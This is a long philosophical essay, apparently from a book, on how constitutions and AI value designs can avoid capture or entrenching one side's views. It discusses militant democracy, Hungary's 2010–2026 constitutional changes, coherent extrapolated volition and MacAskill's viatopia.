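Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer in exile in the United States, argued in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* (1937) that fascism was more a technique for taking power than a set of ideas, and that it succeeded because democracies gave their enemies every right they needed. He wanted democracies to become "militant" by banning private armies and political uniforms, punishing incitement and dissolving subversive parties, even if this meant temporarily restricting basic rights.

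West Germany adopted much of this in its Basic Law of 1949. Article 79 forbids amendments that affect certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states. Under Article 21, a party is unconstitutional if it seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order", but only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban it. The court banned a successor to the Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 2017 it refused to ban the far-right National Democratic Party because it found that the party wanted to abolish the democratic order but had no realistic chance of doing so.

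Rawls gave a similar test in *A Theory of Justice*. He thought a tolerant society should restrict an intolerant group only when the society sincerely and reasonably believes that its security and free institutions are in danger. The test is sensible, but it makes it difficult to decide when to act. In 1928, when the Nazis won less than 3% of the vote, they would probably have seemed too weak to ban. By July 1932 they had almost 14 million voters and some 400,000 stormtroopers, and a ban might have started a civil war.

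The Weimar Republic also had some ways to defend itself. Authorities banned the Nazi party for a time after Hitler's failed coup in 1923, and the central government banned the stormtroopers in April 1932. Two months later a new chancellor, Franz von Papen, lifted that ban because he wanted Hitler to tolerate his government. The Basic Law guards against this by letting a court, rather than a chancellor, decide whether to ban a party, which helps only while the court is independent.

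A state that defends itself in this way is no longer neutral among political aims. On the usual reading of the Basic Law, Germans may campaign to bring back the monarchy, but no majority may restore it by amendment. The protected principles are also vague, so judges have to decide what they mean. In 1975 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed abortion in the first 12 weeks, partly because it held that human dignity extends to the unborn. Voters who disagreed could not amend the principle of dignity, so they had to hope that later judges would read it differently.

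The power to exclude parties can also be abused. Thailand's Constitutional Court dissolved the Move Forward party in August 2024, a year after it won more seats than any other party. Move Forward had campaigned to soften the law against insulting the king, and the court treated this as an attempt to overthrow the constitutional monarchy. The judges used the same kind of power that Loewenstein recommended against a party that wanted more freedom of speech.

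Public reason faces the same danger, at least when officials enforce it. Rawls wrote in *Political Liberalism* that doctrines that reject democratic freedoms need containing, "like war and disease". He had in mind people who would deny others their basic rights. A government that wanted to silence Vicki Frost, or the parents in Maryland, could call them unreasonable for rejecting even-handed teaching, although they wanted only an exemption from it. The danger is smaller if "reasonable" is only a standard for how citizens ought to argue, as Rawls mostly intended, and carries no legal penalty.

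### Hungary since 2010

Hungary's constitution had no unamendable core, and until recently its politics were much less violent than Weimar's. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the list vote, which gave it more than two-thirds of the seats, enough to amend the constitution. The existing constitution required four-fifths of parliament to approve the rules for preparing a new one. But a two-thirds majority could repeal that requirement, and Fidesz did so. In 2011 it passed a new constitution without opposition votes or a referendum, and then a new election law.

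Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, compares the last two elections, whose figures the table sets beside those for 2010 and 2014.

| Election | Winner | Winner's votes | Winner's seats | Runner-up's votes | Runner-up's seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 68% | 19% | 15% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 67% | 26% | 19% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% | 37% | 28% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 54% | 70% | 38% | 26% |

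Fidesz won its first supermajority under the old election rules, without having to rig them. The election law it then passed helped it keep two-thirds of the seats in 2014 with only 45% of the vote. But a bonus for the largest party helps whichever party is largest, and in April 2026 that was Tisza, led by Péter Magyar. Fidesz had kept holding elections it could lose, and Végh (2026) notes in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* that it lost within the system it had built to entrench itself.

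Winning the election would not have been enough to undo what Fidesz had done. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*, describes other defences. Fidesz had given the heads of courts and oversight bodies long terms, so its appointees would outlast it. It had also greatly extended the use of "cardinal laws", which need two-thirds of parliament to pass or change. These covered about 35 areas, including family policy and taxation. A Budget Council could veto the budget, and the president could dissolve parliament if it had not passed one by the end of March.

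If Tisza's 54% of the vote had brought it 54% of the seats, it could have formed a government but changed none of these laws. It could reverse Orbán's measures mainly because Orbán's election law turned a modest majority of votes into a very large majority of seats. Hungary is therefore encouraging evidence that people can undo a capture, but poor evidence that they usually can. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *Constitutional Reconstruction and Removal of Veto Players* points to Poland, where officials aligned with the previous government have obstructed its successor's attempts to rebuild the constitutional order.

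### Undoing capture with the same tools

On 13 July 2026 Tisza used its supermajority to pass the 17th amendment to the constitution. The amendment cut short the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom a Fidesz parliament had elected in 2024. It set an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which removed four of them, including the court's president. It also narrowed the scope of cardinal laws and abolished the Budget Council's veto. Some provisions limit Tisza's own power by letting the court's judges choose their own president and review laws on public finances again.

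Human Rights Watch, in *Hungary* (2026), accepted that the government had a mandate to repair the damage but objected to its methods. The public had five days to comment on the draft. The government chose not to use the impeachment process already in the constitution. The new age limit recalled 2011, when Fidesz lowered the retirement age for judges to 62 to force out senior ones. The European Union's top court found that change unlawful. According to Daily News Hungary, Sulyok complained that Tisza wanted in "16 weeks" the control that Fidesz had needed "16 years" to build.

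In *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the constitutional lawyer Nóra Chronowski defends President Sulyok's removal as an exceptional and temporary step. She notes that Fidesz had itself used the constitution to end the terms of the Supreme Court's president and the data protection commissioner. These precedents are weak support, because European courts ruled against Hungary in both cases. She is more persuasive about Sulyok, who had signed Fidesz's constitutional changes in 2025 without comment and began to defend the independence of institutions when his job was at risk.

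The best argument for bypassing impeachment is that the Constitutional Court would have conducted it. When Sulyok asked the court whether an amendment could end an official's term, seven judges withdrew over conflicts of interest, and the court's president took the case off the agenda. The Bulwark's *What Does Hungary's New President Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?* adds that Orbán's appointees could together have sabotaged the transition, so the government had to remove them before it wrote a new constitution. This may well be true, but any later government with two-thirds of the seats could say the same about Tisza's appointees, and Gizińska warns that the amendment gives such a government a precedent.

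The new term limits show how a rule can treat everyone alike and still help one side. Nobody may now serve more than 12 years in parliament, counting past service. This will stop 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from standing again, while Tisza is a new party. An earlier amendment, passed in June, retroactively limited prime ministers to eight years in office, which prevents Orbán from returning to the post. One can defend term limits on neutral grounds, but it is hard to believe that the drafters did not notice whom the limits would affect.

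Magyar has promised to write the permanent constitution differently. On 4 December the government published a draft law for the process, which Molnár (2026) describes in *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*. A body of 40 people would help prepare the text. The governing party would name 10 of them, the opposition in parliament six and parties outside parliament four. Civil organisations, legal institutions and academics would name the rest. The process should take about a year and end in a referendum.

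The referendum could fail even if most voters like the text. In Hungary a referendum is valid only if more than half of all eligible voters cast a valid ballot, so opponents may do better by staying at home than by voting no. *Az ellenzék tehet keresztbe Magyar Péter alkotmányozási terveinek* (2026), published in Magyar Nemzet, a newspaper critical of the government, suggests that the current rules could easily make the vote invalid. The government could relax the turnout rule first, but it would then be changing the rules of a vote it wanted to win.

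Tisza also plans an election law that would make it unlikely for any party to win two-thirds of the seats again, according to Noviny.sk's *Maďarská strana Tisza plánuje zmenu. Chce obmedziť možnosť získať ústavnú väčšinu* (2026). If Tisza passes the law, it would give up an advantage that Fidesz kept and help protect Hungary from another Orbán. But the law would also make Tisza's own constitution much harder to change, because later parliaments would seldom have the seats to amend it.

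The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutions, has yet to give its opinion on the removal of the president. It is due to adopt one on 11 or 12 December, as Sereg (2026) reports in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*. Kim Lane Scheppele, a scholar of Hungarian constitutional politics, told ECPS that recovery depends on reforming the Constitutional Court, restoring judicial checks and redesigning the electoral system (*Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary*). According to the interview, the real test of democracy will be the next election, when Tisza will be the party with something to lose.

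### Does neutrality protect people from a captured state?

If founders cannot be sure who will control the state, they might try to limit what anyone can do with it. George Sher, who rejects neutrality, considers such an argument in *Beyond Neutrality* (1997) and calls it "prophylactic neutrality". Governments need force and money to do their job, and can use both to oppress people. If they may not act on any conception of the good, they have fewer reasons to oppress anyone.

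Sher replies that strong legal rights against the state can give citizens the same protection, so the state can promote good ways of life without endangering them. He points to the United States, which funds the arts and regulates public obscenity while protecting its citizens' rights. Clarke answers that these rights may themselves be a form of neutrality. If only constitutional essentials need to be neutral, as Rawls held, the American example does not show that people would be safe without neutrality. Clarke's reply is fair, but it doesn't show that neutrality is what keeps Americans safe.

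Clarke's own argument for neutrality is a wager. We do not know whether the true conception of the good would justify oppression, as it might if God exists and requires a certain kind of worship. If it would, a perfectionist state could become oppressive because its ideals were right, but if not, a neutral state loses only the benefits of some perfectionist policies. Since oppression is much worse than missing those benefits, Clarke thinks we should bet on neutrality.

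But in Clarke's example, neutrality also risks a very large loss. If God does require worship, and forced worship could save people, then a neutral state would let them lose something far more important than a subsidised opera. Clarke can deny that force would work, as Locke did, but then the true good would not justify oppression in the first place. Or he can say that freedom from oppression matters more than salvation, but a believer would reject that value judgment. Clarke acknowledges that a perfectionist could accept justified oppression, and says only that this would be a bold move.

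Clarke also claims that a perfectionist state must be more likely to oppress people, because it has all the neutral state's reasons for acting and some further ones. But reasons can also count against a policy. An official who wants to close a newspaper for the sake of public order has an extra reason to leave it open if he thinks that independent thought is part of a good life. Clarke considers this possibility and replies that we cannot know whether ideas about the good life would lead to more oppression or less on balance. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it undercuts his claim that perfectionism must be the riskier choice.

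Neutrality gives even less protection once somebody has captured the state, because a captor can nearly always find a neutral reason for what he does. Sher observed that a neutral government may still oppress people in the name of prosperity or state security, and the decree of February 1933 appealed to security. Fidesz's lower retirement age applied to every judge. A requirement of neutral justification therefore mostly restrains officials who are already willing to obey it. Sher's rights protect people no better if the captor appoints the judges who enforce them. Locke's point about capture still favors neutrality, because a captor who finds no official church has to build one, and people may notice him doing it.

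### Easy to change or hard to change?

A founder therefore faces a dilemma. If later generations can easily change the rules, the first group to win a large enough majority can change them for good. If they cannot, the founder has locked in his own choices. Kelsen accepted the risk of losing everything to a hostile majority, while the Basic Law locks in some rules to avoid that risk.

One compromise is to require a delay, which slows down capture but also slows down its repair. Sweden amends its constitution by passing the same text twice, with a general election between the two votes. If Hungary had required this in 2010 for both its constitution and its election law, Fidesz would have had to face the voters in 2014 under the old election law, with 45% support, before it could entrench anything. But Tisza would have faced the same delay in 2026, and Orbán's president and judges could have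 stayed in office until about 2030.

Entrenchment is also only as good as what the founders choose to entrench. Article V of the United States Constitution forbade any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the slave trade. In March 1861 Congress went further and approved an amendment that would have permanently barred any later amendment authorising Congress to abolish slavery in the states. The Civil War intervened, and too few states ratified it. Its sponsors were using an unamendable clause to prevent war and preserve stability.

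Article 146 of the Basic Law lets the German people replace it by freely adopting a new constitution. People who want to protect the whole human future, as MacAskill does with viatopia, may be unwilling to include such a provision, because someone who captured the procedure could use it.

The most defensible rules to entrench are those that let people correct other mistakes, such as regular elections, a free opposition and an honest count. A founder who protects only these can be wrong about taxes, schools and religion without making those errors permanent. But if the American framers had entrenched the electorate of 1787 along with these rules, they would have guaranteed free competition for office while permanently barring nearly all women and enslaved people from voting.

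## Does following humanity's extrapolated wishes avoid taking sides?

In 1787, the framers of the US Constitution could not know what Americans would think about slavery or votes for women after two more centuries of argument. If they had owned a machine that could work this out, they could have told it to follow the answer instead of entrenching their own views. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal to do something like this for all of humanity, using an extremely powerful AI.

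### How CEV would work

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred decides to take box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew what was inside. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and says he is protecting other people. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his wish to kill Steve if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

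The AI would estimate what everyone alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". The last condition means the AI would model people arguing with and influencing each other rather than thinking alone. It would then act only where their extrapolated wishes cohere.

Coherence requires that many people want the same thing, that their wishes be clear and predictable, and that nobody strongly oppose them. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling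 everyone's life with them.

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI should leave a choice to people when their extrapolated wishes diverge. His example on Arbital is pizza toppings, which the AI should ignore because people would still disagree about them however much they knew. If the AI found no coherence anywhere, it should shut down safely. Even a successful CEV need not be permanent, because its main task is to find out what people would want to replace it with, which might be a legislature or a different AI.

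### Why Yudkowsky thought it would be fair

Yudkowsky described AI programmers as "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no more say over humanity's future than anyone else. He complained that people thinking about AI morality kept drawing up short lists of principles without asking what would happen if the list was wrong. Slavery once seemed normal, and some common practice of ours may look as bad to people who have thought for longer. A fixed list would prevent such moral growth, whereas CEV is supposed to anticipate it.

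He also wanted to give people no reason to fight over the design. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who are building such an AI and fear ruining the future of Islam by mistake. They consider what they would tell an atheist American Jew who was building one. The American would ignore advice to obey the Qur'an, so they would tell him to extrapolate a wiser version of himself, and to include everyone else in case his own errors ran too deep. The American could give them the same advice, and both sides can accept it because each expects its own view to survive reflection.

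This argument can persuade only people who admit they might be wrong and trust reflection to correct them. A believer who thinks it sinful to let a machine revise God's commands has a reason to fight CEV. Yudkowsky applies the argument only to projects that are cautious in this way, and says he does not know whether even they would agree.

Yudkowsky also accepted that the programmers' choices would make a huge difference, since "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." But he refused to write any rights into the initial design, because he expected that if he listed ten, he would get at least three wrong. This left him with the slaveholding majority's problem in a new form. If 80% of extrapolated humanity turned out to be selfish, they might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, and might also deprive the other 20% of their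 say. He called this "a real possibility". As a possible safeguard, he suggested a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and say yes or no. The programmers could switch the AI off but not steer it, and they should try no more than about three designs, because to keep trying until they liked the result would be gerrymandering.

Yudkowsky had doubts about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) early on, writing that parts of the 2004 paper were out of date within two days and that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. In his later account on Arbital, he treats CEV as far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI. He also suggests letting the extrapolated selves of the project's contributors veto the result. After a veto, the AI would start again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors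 could veto the second result too. This would help against a selfish majority, but it gives the contributors a power that nobody else has, which is what Yudkowsky had set out to avoid.

### What the designer still has to choose

Someone must first decide whose wishes count. On Arbital, Yudkowsky chooses all living humans. He leaves out animals because we might be wrong to include them, their extrapolated wishes might be horrible, and extrapolated humans can protect them if that is right. But he notes that programmers could use the same reasons to extrapolate only themselves and trust their own extrapolated kindness towards everyone else. He therefore relies on a further, political reason: living people, unlike animals, can object to being left out. This reason does not cover infants or uncontacted tribes, whom he includes mainly because leaving them out would be unkind.

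A commenter on the Arbital page lists several alternative electorates: everyone who has ever lived, people who would have lived in the future, or people weighted by their present influence. The commenter adds that equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, which makes equal voting a poor way to avoid a conflict with them. Choosing an electorate raises the boundary problem again, and here the first electorate would also decide whether anyone else may ever join.

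The designer must also decide whether to extrapolate one collective will or grant each person's wish separately. Yudkowsky chose the collective version because a collective can later decide to let individuals go their own way, whereas separate individuals could not undo a mistake in the rules that divide them. He admitted that if libertarians are right, his design is wrong, since it allows a majority to coerce people.

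How far to extrapolate, and how to combine the results, can matter just as much. Suppose the AI considers whether the 1,000 townspeople would want their dam. The 100 who think the river is holy care ten times as much as anyone else. The programmers could model each person learning the facts and thinking for a year among friends and family, or the whole town living and arguing together for 50 years. After one year, all 100 believers still oppose the dam, and 700 of the other 900 want it. After 50 years, 80 of the believers no longer think the river is holy. They care no more than anyone else, and they want the dam too.

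| How people reflect | People for | People against | Strength for | Strength against | Result by heads | Result by strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year among their own | 700 | 300 | 700 | 1,200 | Dam | No dam |
| 50 years with everyone | 780 | 220 | 780 | 400 | Dam | Dam |

If the programmers weigh strength of feeling, as Yudkowsky suggests, one year of reflection and 50 years of reflection give opposite answers. Both lengths are defensible, since one year keeps the extrapolated people recognisably like the real ones and 50 years gives mistakes more time to come to light. But Vicki Frost, who objected to her daughter's reading class, would probably see the 50 years as a much larger version of that class.

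The AI might instead find that the town has no coherent wish and leave the matter alone. The townspeople would then vote, and the dam would pass. So leaving a choice open also favours someone, in this case the present majority.

If the extrapolated wishes bargain with each other, the designer must decide what happens when bargaining fails. One proposal is to let a randomly chosen person rule. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the other 99%, the expected value of failure is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. They would therefore agree to anything the 1% demanded short of the hell itself. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky credited Thomas Cederborg with pointing out this flaw, and added that anyone who might miss it, possibly including himself, could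 not be relied on to implement CEV.

### Galaxy Joe

One reply is to let people's own wishes settle these choices too, and Yudkowsky says the AI should extrapolate us "as we wish that extrapolated". In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave reasons to doubt that this would yield a single answer, though he was criticizing the broader ethical view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of that person would value.

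Carlsmith imagined a version of himself with complete information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light in complicated patterns. He can't explain why, except that it is a little like happiness and a little like abstract jazz, and he thinks the machines are probably not conscious. The ordinary Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe says would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that a human brain cannot grasp, or he may have become an alien whose opinion should not matter to Carlsmith.

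Yudkowsky's rule makes it easier for distant selves to forbid things than to command them. This helps somewhat, since it would keep galaxy Joe from building his machines on his authority alone. But galaxy Joe's verdict on the puppies is a prohibition, which is the kind of advice the rule gives the most weight.

The underlying difficulty is telling insight from what Carlsmith calls mind-hacking. If a clever speaker convinces you that two and two make five, you can check the arithmetic and find that he misled you. But suppose a novel with no false statements turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist may call the book brainwashing, but if it converted him, he would say it had given him insight. If there are no facts about value apart from what people would value on reflection, nothing else can settle whether he was right before or after. Distrusting every influence that could have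 persuaded people of anything at all would seem to rule out too much, since people become attached to whatever town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing.

Carlsmith considers choosing a procedure without consulting anyone's attitudes, for example by giving everyone full information. But people with full information may still not know how to resolve conflicts between their values, and they may reach different conclusions if they learn the same facts in a different order. A second option is to use the procedure that a person now prefers. But people are often as undecided about how to reflect as about anything else, and they might discover on reflection that their present preference is mistaken. The remaining option is to use the procedure that an idealized version of the person would prefer. This is circular, because one must already know how to idealize the person. The standard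 is also too easy to satisfy, since a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

Yudkowsky partly anticipated the circularity. He would start from a person's present idea of wisdom, imagine that person slightly wiser by that standard, ask what the wiser person would count as wisdom, and repeat until the answer stopped changing. This gives the process a starting point, but different starting points may lead to different outcomes. He accepted this as long as each outcome was a good place to live.

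Carlsmith still sees some use in idealization. Nearly all of his plausible idealized selves might agree on some things, such as not devoting their resources to torturing cats. He would treat these selves as advisers and decide for himself which of them to trust. This seems sensible for one person thinking about his own values, but it is harder to apply to CEV, because the designer would be choosing everyone else's advisers as well as his own.

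### Why correct people's wishes at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, raised a more basic problem. If wishes are what make things valuable, why not use the wishes people actually have? Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, reports Enoch's comparison with a watch. It makes sense to change the battery because there is a correct time that the watch might fail to show. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to repair. In the same way, correcting people's wishes seems to assume that there is a right answer for them to find.

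Sobel replies that the correction is meant to show people what their options are really like. To find someone's favourite ice cream, a careful tester would let her cleanse her palate between flavours and make sure she was equally hungry for each. None of this assumes that one flavour is objectively best. If she wants pistachio only because she is wrong about how it tastes, then in a sense she does not want pistachio. Enoch was not persuaded, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

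Sobel's reply seems right about Fred and the diamond, so it supports Yudkowsky's condition that people should know more. It gives less support to the other conditions. Fifty years of growing up with other people would teach the believers what a dam is like, but would also change what they care about. Even informing people has limits. Sobel argued in earlier work that someone who has had many first kisses can no longer experience another as a person who had never kissed anyone would.

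The answer to Enoch's question also determines which of Rawls's kinds of procedural justice CEV resembles, and either answer creates a difficulty. If there are independent facts about value, CEV is like a trial, and we need evidence that it tends to find them. If there are none, CEV is more like a fair bet, and its defenders must show that its terms are fair. They can't do this by saying that wiser people would accept the terms, because the terms determine who counts as wiser.

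### Should AIs have a say?

In 2024, Carlsmith returned to CEV and asked why it should count only humans' wishes. Yudkowsky had included all of humanity for the sake of fairness and cooperation, although many humans may have values the programmers dislike. By the time anyone could carry out CEV, people might share the world with AIs that are at least as intelligent as humans, have interests that matter morally, and hold different values from ours. Excluding these AIs only because they are not human would be arbitrary. The programmers could argue that the AIs' values would make the future worse by our standards, but the same argument could be made about many people.

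Carlsmith thinks tolerance should have limits. In one of his examples, a group of people obey the law, treat everyone well and like to fill their gardens with paperclips. He thinks a liberal society should leave them alone, but it need not give the same freedom to someone who wants to use his garden as a torture chamber. He would make a similar distinction among AIs.

Someone could answer, as Yudkowsky does about animals, that extrapolated humans would include AIs if that were right. But the programmers could offer the rest of humanity the same assurance, and most people would find it inadequate. A stronger, practical objection is that if every AI counted equally, an owner could create a million votes by copying his AI a million times. Carlsmith admits that the details are difficult and does not propose a voting system. His argument still shows that including only "all living humans" is a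 moral choice.

### Fair principles or permanent disagreement

The DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel starts from the same worry about imposing values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true moral theory. He considers an overlapping consensus on human rights, a choice behind a veil of ignorance, and democratic methods of combining people's views. He also doubts that programmers can avoid moral choices by having an AI learn values from human behaviour, because someone would still have to decide whose behaviour it learns from and whether to leave out sociopaths or fundamentalists.

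Where Gabriel's approach relies on agreement among people as they are, it has an advantage over CEV, because those people can read the principles and object to them. But they may all share the same mistake, as Lincoln and Douglas did about votes for black people, whereas CEV is designed to use what both men would have thought later. Gabriel's approach also requires someone to choose among the fair processes, and the earlier problems with veils and voting rules suggest that this choice would not be neutral either.

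In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo and colleagues (2025) reject the hope of agreement. They think that CEV treats deep disagreements as mistakes that enough intelligence would remove, but that many will last because they come from different interests and ways of life. A legislature can pass laws even though its members want different things, because they follow shared rules of conduct. Leibo and colleagues would rather improve such institutions, and spread power among many of them, than look for values that everyone would share. They warn that the search itself may become coercive, since people who do not fit the chosen model of reason come to look like errors.

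The charge about agreement is partly unfair to Yudkowsky, who thought it unlikely that everyone would share a single moral theory and wanted the AI to leave people alone where they differed. Leibo and colleagues are more persuasive about reasoning. Communities disagree about what counts as a good argument, and some give weight to sacred texts or to the wisdom of their elders. To model a person who has heard all the arguments and judged them well, the programmers must decide how much weight a sacred text deserves. That decision could discount a believer's views before the AI considers any question about how to live.

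Their alternative relies on spreading power and on institutions that manage disagreement. Such institutions work best when each side can live with the result, but the compromises over slavery kept the peace for decades at the expense of enslaved people, who had no part in them. Spreading power also works only if nobody has already gained enough to ignore everyone else. Yudkowsky was asking what programmers should do if they already had that much power, and telling them to negotiate is good advice only if they cannot refuse.

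### Which objections does CEV answer?

CEV is most useful for correcting mistakes. If someone wants a policy only because they have the facts wrong, or would regret it after almost any kind of reflection, CEV should catch the mistake, provided the AI works as intended. That is an improvement on imposing a creed. But CEV does not help when different kinds of reflection lead to different values, because the designer determines the result by choosing which kind to use. Humanity could later replace the design, but only if its wishes, as extrapolated by the first design, favoured a change.

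Following humanity's extrapolated wishes also weakens one cause of backlash. People have less to fight over while nobody knows what the AI will do, much as they have less reason to fight over a voting rule 300 years before the vote. But once the AI acts, those who dislike the result may have no later chance to change it. Yudkowsky thought the AI should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they ought to work out their own philosophies. He may be right about philosophy, but experiments on fair treatment suggest that people resent a decision less when someone has listened to them.

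The complaint about authority mostly still applies. Counting every living person equally is fairer than asking only the programmers, but nobody has agreed to anything, which is also Dworkin's objection to Rawls's hypothetical contract. Yudkowsky accepts a similar point in ordinary life. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He makes an exception for a powerful AI because it could predict Fred far better and because Fred's mistakes could be far more dangerous. Better prediction makes the AI less likely to be wrong about Fred, but it does not show that Fred has given it permission.

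CEV moves the danger of capture almost entirely to the design stage. A group that controlled the programmers could choose the electorate, the length of reflection or the bargaining rule, and then describe the outcome as humanity's own wish. The Last Judge might refuse an obviously monstrous outcome, but would struggle to recognise one slightly rigged in somebody's favour. Investigators in Kansas could compare the votes cast with a census of eligible voters, but nobody could check the votes of extrapolated people that way, because the only record of those votes would come from the machine.

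## Would a long reflection keep the future open?

The long reflection would put off irreversible decisions while living people do the thinking that coherent extrapolated volition would leave to a machine.

### Ten thousand years of debate

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the idea of a long reflection in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. *What is existential security?* quotes his three-phase strategy for humanity: reach existential security, hold the long reflection, then achieve our potential. Existential security means that the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe is low and stays low. Ord thinks people could then take centuries to compare the futures open to them. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he said they would discuss questions such as whether all humans should keep certain qualities in common and how to govern a growing number of planets.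 He imagines a public conversation that people could join if they wished.

MacAskill has described a more demanding version. In interviews reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he imagined perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, without moving to the stars or building civilisation in any particular way. In one interview he suggested a million years. He would let AI supply arguments but leave the judgments to people, at least at first. He thought it would be reckless to tell a machine to work out what is right and then do it.

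He compared the wait to the time a person spends thinking before choosing a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is one part in 100,000, or about seven hours of an 80-year life. But a person who thinks for seven hours about a career gets to have it, while hardly any of the people who lived during the reflection would see its outcome. If 10 billion people were alive at a time and each lived 80 years, about 1.25 trillion would live and die during it. Jefferson thought a constitution lapsed after 19 years, and by his reckoning people would have to renew this arrangement more than 500 times.

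MacAskill now thinks AI could do so much thinking so quickly that a plan for reflection should not require a long duration. Stefan Torges answers, in the subtitle of a November 2026 Forethought essay, that AI "can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming". That seems right about at least some changes of mind. A person can read a summary of another way of life in an hour, but may need to live among its followers for years to see what they value in it.

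### What counts as a viatopia

MacAskill's newer, more general idea is viatopia, and the long reflection is one form it could take. In his essay for Forethought, he defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today, so there is about one chance in 10,000 of anything better. These are the probabilities a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. An "outcome" is the whole history of a society, including how it reached its final state.

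Suppose a best feasible outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0.

| Society | Possible futures | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable but stuck | 45 for certain | 45 | No |
| Open debate | 70% chance of 80, 30% chance of 10 | 59 | Yes |
| A creed fixed for ever | 55% chance of 100, 45% chance of 0 | 55 | Yes |

The third society qualifies even though its founders have closed every question. MacAskill would presumably deny that any creed we could write today has a 55% chance of being right, and the record of past utopias supports him. He also allows that someone who thinks a bad process spoils a good result may value the whole history less. For people who reject numerical values, he suggests instead requiring a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. The fixed creed would fail that test. But neither test requires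 openness, which MacAskill recommends because he expects it to improve the odds.

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians decide what the ideal society is and aim for it. Protopians, as the futurist Kevin Kelly calls them, fix the most urgent problems one at a time, an approach Karl Popper had earlier called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill distrusts utopias, and he also thinks piecemeal reformers have no way to choose when several huge problems arrive together. For example, they may have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain time for wisdom and security. In a footnote he links the piecemeal approach, rather than his own, to liberal neutrality. His claim for viatopia is only that people can recognise a good waystation before they know the destination, as lost hikers know to make for higher ground.

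### Who could reject the list?

MacAskill gives a provisional list of ten things a viatopia might contain. The first five are goods for a whole society, modelled on Rawls's primary goods, and the other five are conditions for steering well. Some people could oppose any item on the list.

| Item | Who could reject it |
|---|---|
| Material abundance | Religious orders and ascetics who think wealth corrupts |
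| Science and technology | Amish districts, which refuse machines that would weaken the community |
| Coordination to avoid war | Nationalists who fear a world government, and people who honour martial virtue |
| Gains from trade | Followers of Gandhi's ideal of local self-sufficiency |
| Very low catastrophic risk | People who think suffering outweighs any good the future could hold |
| Keeping many futures possible | Anyone who thinks some futures are wicked and should be impossible |
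| Reflection on values | Believers who regard doubt as a temptation |
| Debate in which better arguments win | Traditions that give scripture or elders the last word |
| Decisions that help people get what they value | Buddhists who think craving is the source of suffering |
| Stability | Jefferson, and revolutionaries generally |

Some of these objections are stronger than others. Nearly everyone who wants anything from the future needs humanity to survive, so few people oppose low risk. Abundance is also fairly easy to defend, because a monk can keep a vow of poverty in a rich country. Technology is harder to refuse. An Amish farmer can do without a tractor, but his neighbours' tractors affect the price of the land he hopes to buy for his sons.

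An abolitionist does not want to preserve slavery as an option, so people can object on moral grounds even to keeping many futures possible, which sounds like the most neutral item. MacAskill can agree with the abolitionist, since he also wants society to steer away from dystopias, but then somebody has to decide which futures are dystopias before the reflection begins.

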